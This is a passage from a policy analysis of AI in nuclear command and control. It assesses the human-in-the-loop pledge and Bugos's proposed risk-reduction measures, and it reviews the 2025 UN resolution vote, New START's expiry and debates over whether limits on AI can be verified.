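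Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, suggests that people who take comfort in the principle are picturing someone like Stanislav Petrov. The pledge ensures that a person will be present, but not that the person will have independent data, or the time and confidence to disbelieve what the screen shows.

The officials' best reply, which draws on Cotton's remarks at CSIS, is that staff already frame these decisions by selecting the evidence and drafting the options. They work slowly and leave out data they have no time to process. A program that can process all of it might leave out less. If the options arrive in minutes rather than hours, the president also has more time to question them. Cotton spoke of using validated data and said he had written rules for his command on what it may and may not do with AI. The 2022 pledge, unlike the Biden-Xi statement, also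 calls for people to be involved in informing the decision.

It is fair to compare AI with the staff work it would assist rather than with a perfect briefing. But when staff prepare the options, a president can ask an officer why one is missing and get an answer from somebody who is accountable for it. An officer who has only approved a program's list may not know why. Cotton did not describe his rules at the event, so his audience could not judge whether they address this problem.

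Officials' arguments about time are also in tension. In the posture review, the U.S. Department of Defense expected time for full deliberation in the most plausible scenarios, but Cotton justified the new tools partly by citing time-sensitive ones. AI's speed is more useful when time is short, but staff then have less chance to check its work and the person in the loop has less chance to exercise judgement. The pledge therefore offers the least protection in the crises Bugos was writing about, where there is very little time.

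The pledge also does not cover conventional war. In a scenario from Klare and Liang, one nuclear-armed country uses AI to plan a limited strike on another's conventional forces. Software trained on incomplete data may give too little weight to escalation and produce a plan that hits the enemy's nuclear command facilities. An officer could approve that plan without breaking the pledge, because it does not involve a decision to use nuclear weapons. The enemy might still mistake the strike for the start of an attack on its nuclear forces. Cotton acknowledged a related problem in his October speech, when he called for research into "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes" and into the cascading effects of AI models, while his command was already developing its own tools.

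## The limits Bugos proposed and what became of them

Bugos proposed a "tool kit" of measures for governments to combine as politics allows, rather than a ban on AI in nuclear command and control. She thought governments could achieve the near-term measures (hotlines, shared definitions, norms, unilateral steps and confidence-building measures) within five years, or by about mid-2028. She expected formal agreements to take ten years or more. By late 2026 governments had tried some of the talks and norms, but the New START treaty had expired.

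### Hotlines and talks about AI

Participants in Bugos's workshops made hotlines a top priority for every technology they discussed. If software reports an attack, a leader can use a hotline to ask the other capital about it before responding. This reduces uncertainty but uses up some of the few minutes available. The other side must also answer, which Bugos calls a political problem. In November 2023, for example, the United States proposed a crisis hotline to Beijing, along with notifications of missile launches and steps to avoid clashes in space. Six months later, Liang and Kuramitsu reported, American officials had received no "substantive response", and China had declined a follow-up meeting.

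Shared definitions should prevent misunderstandings, since two governments cannot easily limit something they define differently. Bugos acknowledges that AI is hard to define because its military uses are so varied. Governments have made little progress on this, and in September 2026 Kimball wrote that even the human-in-the-loop principle had no agreed definitions.

Bugos proposed that American, Russian and Chinese scientists exchange information on AI safety and standards, AI that might go into NC3, and how well people can interpret and control AI models. The exchanges were meant to discourage arms racing based on guesswork. The nearest official attempt came on 14 May 2024, when American and Chinese delegations met in Geneva to discuss the risks of AI. The day before, a US spokesperson would not confirm that nuclear command and control would be a priority. According to the American summary,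 the two sides discussed their approaches to AI safety, and the United States complained about Chinese misuse of AI. The Chinese delegation criticised American restrictions on exports of computer hardware.

The Geneva talks were narrower than Bugos wanted. Russia did not take part, and there is no confirmation that NC3 was discussed. Informal talks between experts come closer to her proposal, and Lin (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that AI is already a topic in such talks among the nuclear powers. Biden and Xi issued their joint statement on human control six months after Geneva. The Geneva talks may have helped, but the timing alone does not prove it.

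The history of that statement also complicates Bugos's hope that one country's unilateral declaration will lead others to follow. Before the two presidents met in November 2023, news reports said that the United States wanted an agreement on AI in nuclear command, or at least formal talks, but it got neither. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon*, written after that meeting, suggests that the existing American pledge may have made a joint one less attractive to China, because the United States had nothing new to concede. China agreed a year later, so the pledge at most delayed a joint statement.

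### Steps a government can take alone

A country could carry out several of Bugos's proposals without another country's agreement. One is an independent fail-safe review, which looks for ways someone might use a nuclear weapon without authority, by accident or because of a false warning. In 2022 the Pentagon announced that it would commission such a review of its weapons, NC3 and warning systems. Bugos wanted China and Russia to consider doing the same. The announcement came before her report, so it was not a result of it, and the Pentagon promised only to look for weaknesses, not to fix them.

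Bugos suggested that the United States run its old and new NC3 systems side by side until the new one had a proven record of responding as the old one would. As an alternative, she suggested a separate, simpler system for basic retaliation only. She took these ideas from a 2021 book by Lin and meant them as protection against cyberattacks. Running two systems could also expose some AI errors. If the new software reported an attack and the old system did not, officers would know to look more closely.

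That comparison works only for tasks the old system performs, so it offers no baseline for AI that merges intelligence in new ways. It would also miss false data that reached both systems. In November 1979 a training tape in an operational American warning computer caused a false alarm. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have concluded that the attack was real, because a realistic training tape imitates everything the sensors would report. To catch such an error, somebody has to check information other than the sensor data.

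Bugos also wanted all states to set new standards for testing AI-enabled weapons systems, so that developers find faults before a crisis. She expected rivals to support this because a false alarm in any country's early-warning system could be disastrous for all of them. The shortage of realistic data would remain an obstacle, as Mennesson and Harjani (2026) point out in RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*. Governments could adopt stricter tests, or run two systems in parallel, without telling anyone, so a lack of public announcements would not prove that they had ignored either idea.

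Ending launch on warning would address the shortage of time more directly by giving staff longer to check whether an attack was real. Bugos also suggested that the United States consider reducing or eliminating its silo-based missiles, which are the most exposed to a first strike. She described these changes as effective but "more remote". Lin agrees that removing vulnerable missiles would reduce the danger from false warnings, but does not say whether the United States should do it.

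The main objection is that an attack could destroy missiles a country had chosen not to launch. The United States can accept that risk more easily while its submarines remain hidden and able to retaliate, but Bugos and Lin both warn that AI could make submarines easier to find. Nuclear-armed states have not adopted the proposal as a group. In September 2026, Kimball was still urging them to move away from plans for prompt retaliation.

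Another of Bugos's proposals concerns Russia's "Dead Hand", which she describes as an autonomous system for controlling nuclear weapons. She suggested that Moscow state the conditions under which the system would order a launch, without revealing confidential details. Rivals would then be less likely to trigger it by mistake. Lin describes such arrangements differently, writing that in every known case a national leader decides on nuclear use and people pass on the order. A Russian explanation could help clear up the disagreement, although Moscow might have reasons to exaggerate how readily the system would respond.

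### Norms and the United Nations vote

Bugos proposed norms on human control of autonomous weapons, on accountability and on quality standards. Some workshop participants doubted that countries would respect norms in wartime. Others replied that norms at least help identify irresponsible behaviour.

The United States removed the nuclear clause from its declaration on military AI. According to Lawfare, Bonnie Jenkins, then under secretary of state for arms control, said in November 2023 that officials did not want the clause to become a "stumbling block" for countries that might otherwise sign.

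Talks on autonomous weapons have also moved slowly. In November 2026, countries at the United Nations promised to develop regulations by 2028, according to Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). CNA's report under the same headline (2026) says opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers weakened the agreement. The agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding.

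Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the General Assembly first addressed AI in NC3 in late 2025. Resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), demands human control and oversight of NC3 systems until the world eliminates nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this principle and put it into practice. It also asks them to voluntarily tell relevant forums how they do so, as far as national security allows. Bugos had similarly suggested that the five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty use their regular meetings to outline their AI strategies.

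The Assembly adopted the resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It is not legally binding. No nuclear-armed state voted for it. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Mennesson and Harjani report that Russia thought the Assembly should not discuss the subject before the nuclear-armed states had done so. Pakistan objected that the text left out risks outside NC3 and differences in how states manage and disclose their systems.

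Britain, France and the United States jointly objected in France's *Explanation of vote after the vote* (2025) that the resolution did not sufficiently reflect AI's potential benefits. The resolution does mention benefits, but mainly for disarmament, such as better verification. In the same statement, the three countries repeated their 2022 commitment to human control.

They had therefore rejected a resolution whose central demand resembles their own promise. They may have done so partly because the resolution goes further than the promise, which covers only critical actions and requires no explanation. The resolution covers whole NC3 systems and calls on governments to explain how they maintain control.

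The United States also objected to the forum, at least on military AI more generally. It told the committee, in a statement about a companion resolution on military AI, that it would reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It had supported a similar text in 2024. The companion resolution passed by 167 votes to 5, the United Nations reported, and provided for informal exchanges in Geneva, which Kimball called inconclusive.

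Support for human control remains strong among countries without nuclear weapons. Zimbabwe said in its *Explanation of the vote after the vote* (2025) that it had backed resolution 80/23 as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control". In December 2026 the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons also called for human control because of the risks from AI. The nuclear powers did not attend their conference, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

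### The treaties Bugos hoped to build on

Bugos's long-term measures depended heavily on a successor to New START. She suggested that it cover long-range hypersonic missiles and perhaps some autonomous weapons, such as Russia's nuclear-armed Poseidon torpedo. Experts disagreed about whether such a treaty should regulate Poseidon's AI or count each torpedo as a deployed warhead. A limit on the number of torpedoes would be much easier to verify because inspectors would not need to examine software.

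New START expired in February 2026 without a replacement. The Trump administration promised a "new era" of multilateral arms control, but Kimball wrote in September that it had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China. Negotiators could still meet Bugos's ten-year timetable, but they no longer have a treaty to extend to new weapons.

The 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also ended without an agreed outcome, as the previous two had. According to Kimball, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states forced the removal of passages that would have committed them to begin disarmament negotiations, or even to hold urgent discussions. The final draft called only for "constructive dialogue". The United States said it had proposed talks among several nuclear powers on transparency and risk reduction. Kimball doubts that five countries with such different arsenals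 would make quick progress, and wants the United States to begin separate talks with Russia and China immediately.

### Limits that nobody can check

Bugos would prefer governments to verify any limits, but she argues that unverified measures can still reduce the chance of miscalculation and escalation. Lin, who advised her project, is more sceptical about agreements to limit AI. During the Cold War, governments could use satellites to watch rivals build submarines and missile silos, but most AI development is civilian and happens indoors. Inspectors would need to see the code actually running on a computer, and a determined government could disguise the code's purpose. Lin concludes that an agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". A government would also have to give up potentially useful technology without knowing whether its rivals had done the same.

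The two positions are closer than they seem, because cheating matters much more for some measures than for others. Thorough testing makes American warning software less likely to raise a false alarm, even if Russia does not do the same. Parallel running and fail-safe reviews also help a country whose rival does not adopt them. But a country that complied with an agreement not to use AI to find submarines could lose its second-strike forces to a rival that cheated. Lin has mainly this kind of agreement in mind. He welcomes informal talks and considers the movement towards voluntary commitments on military AI an important step.

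Lin's objection does apply to one of Bugos's near-term proposals, a promise between rivals not to launch cyberattacks on each other's NC3. Her report points out that detecting an intruder reveals little about whether it intends to steal information or cause damage. A country that trusted the promise and relaxed its defences could be less safe. Unverified statements are also unlikely to do much to slow an arms race driven by fear of what rivals may be hiding.

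Bugos hopes AI itself will improve verification. It could plausibly help analysts count missiles in satellite images, but those images would not show what software a command centre was using.

Lin therefore wants states to limit their own uses of AI, and offers six signs that a use is less risky:

- Mistakes have minor consequences.
- Companies already use AI for something similar.
- People have time to review the output.
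- They can compare it with a known correct answer.
- The rest of the system works without the AI.
- Safeguards can prevent the worst results of a failure.

Using AI to predict when parts need replacing does well on most of the six signs. Using it to interpret a possible missile attack does badly on the first, third and fourth, because a mistake could be catastrophic, time is short and it may not be clear whether the attack is real until missiles land. Designers could still keep an older way of reading the sensors as a backup if the AI failed. Lin does not combine the signs into a score, so officials who agreed on all six could still disagree about whether to use the software.

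In his July 2026 speech, Kimball proposed firmer rules. AI tools for early warning would remain "physically disconnected" from launch authority, and command systems would include automated "firebreaks", similar to the escalation tripwires Klare and his colleagues urged in 2020. He would also ban AI from selecting targets for nuclear war plans or generating new ones during a conflict. Lin is less strict about using AI to select targets and considers it safer before a war, when people have time to check the results, than during one.

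Physical separation would prevent a warning program from sending a launch order by itself. A government would benefit from this separation even if its rivals did nothing, so the measure does not depend on verification. But a false warning from the program could still lead a president to order a launch over a separate system. Lin's test of whether the rest of the system can work without AI addresses a different danger. Even if a warning program had no connection to the launch system, its failure could leave officers with no way to interpret the sensor data.

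Kimball wants nuclear-armed states to adopt such limits through coordinated action or a binding agreement, report regularly to an international group of experts and allow independent audits. He also proposes that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states freeze their numbers of strategic launchers. Other countries could monitor that freeze from a distance, but not the AI rules. A country's own auditors, with access to secret facilities, could inspect the code and the connections between systems. A rival would still have to trust their findings, and operators could reconnect the systems after the auditors left.
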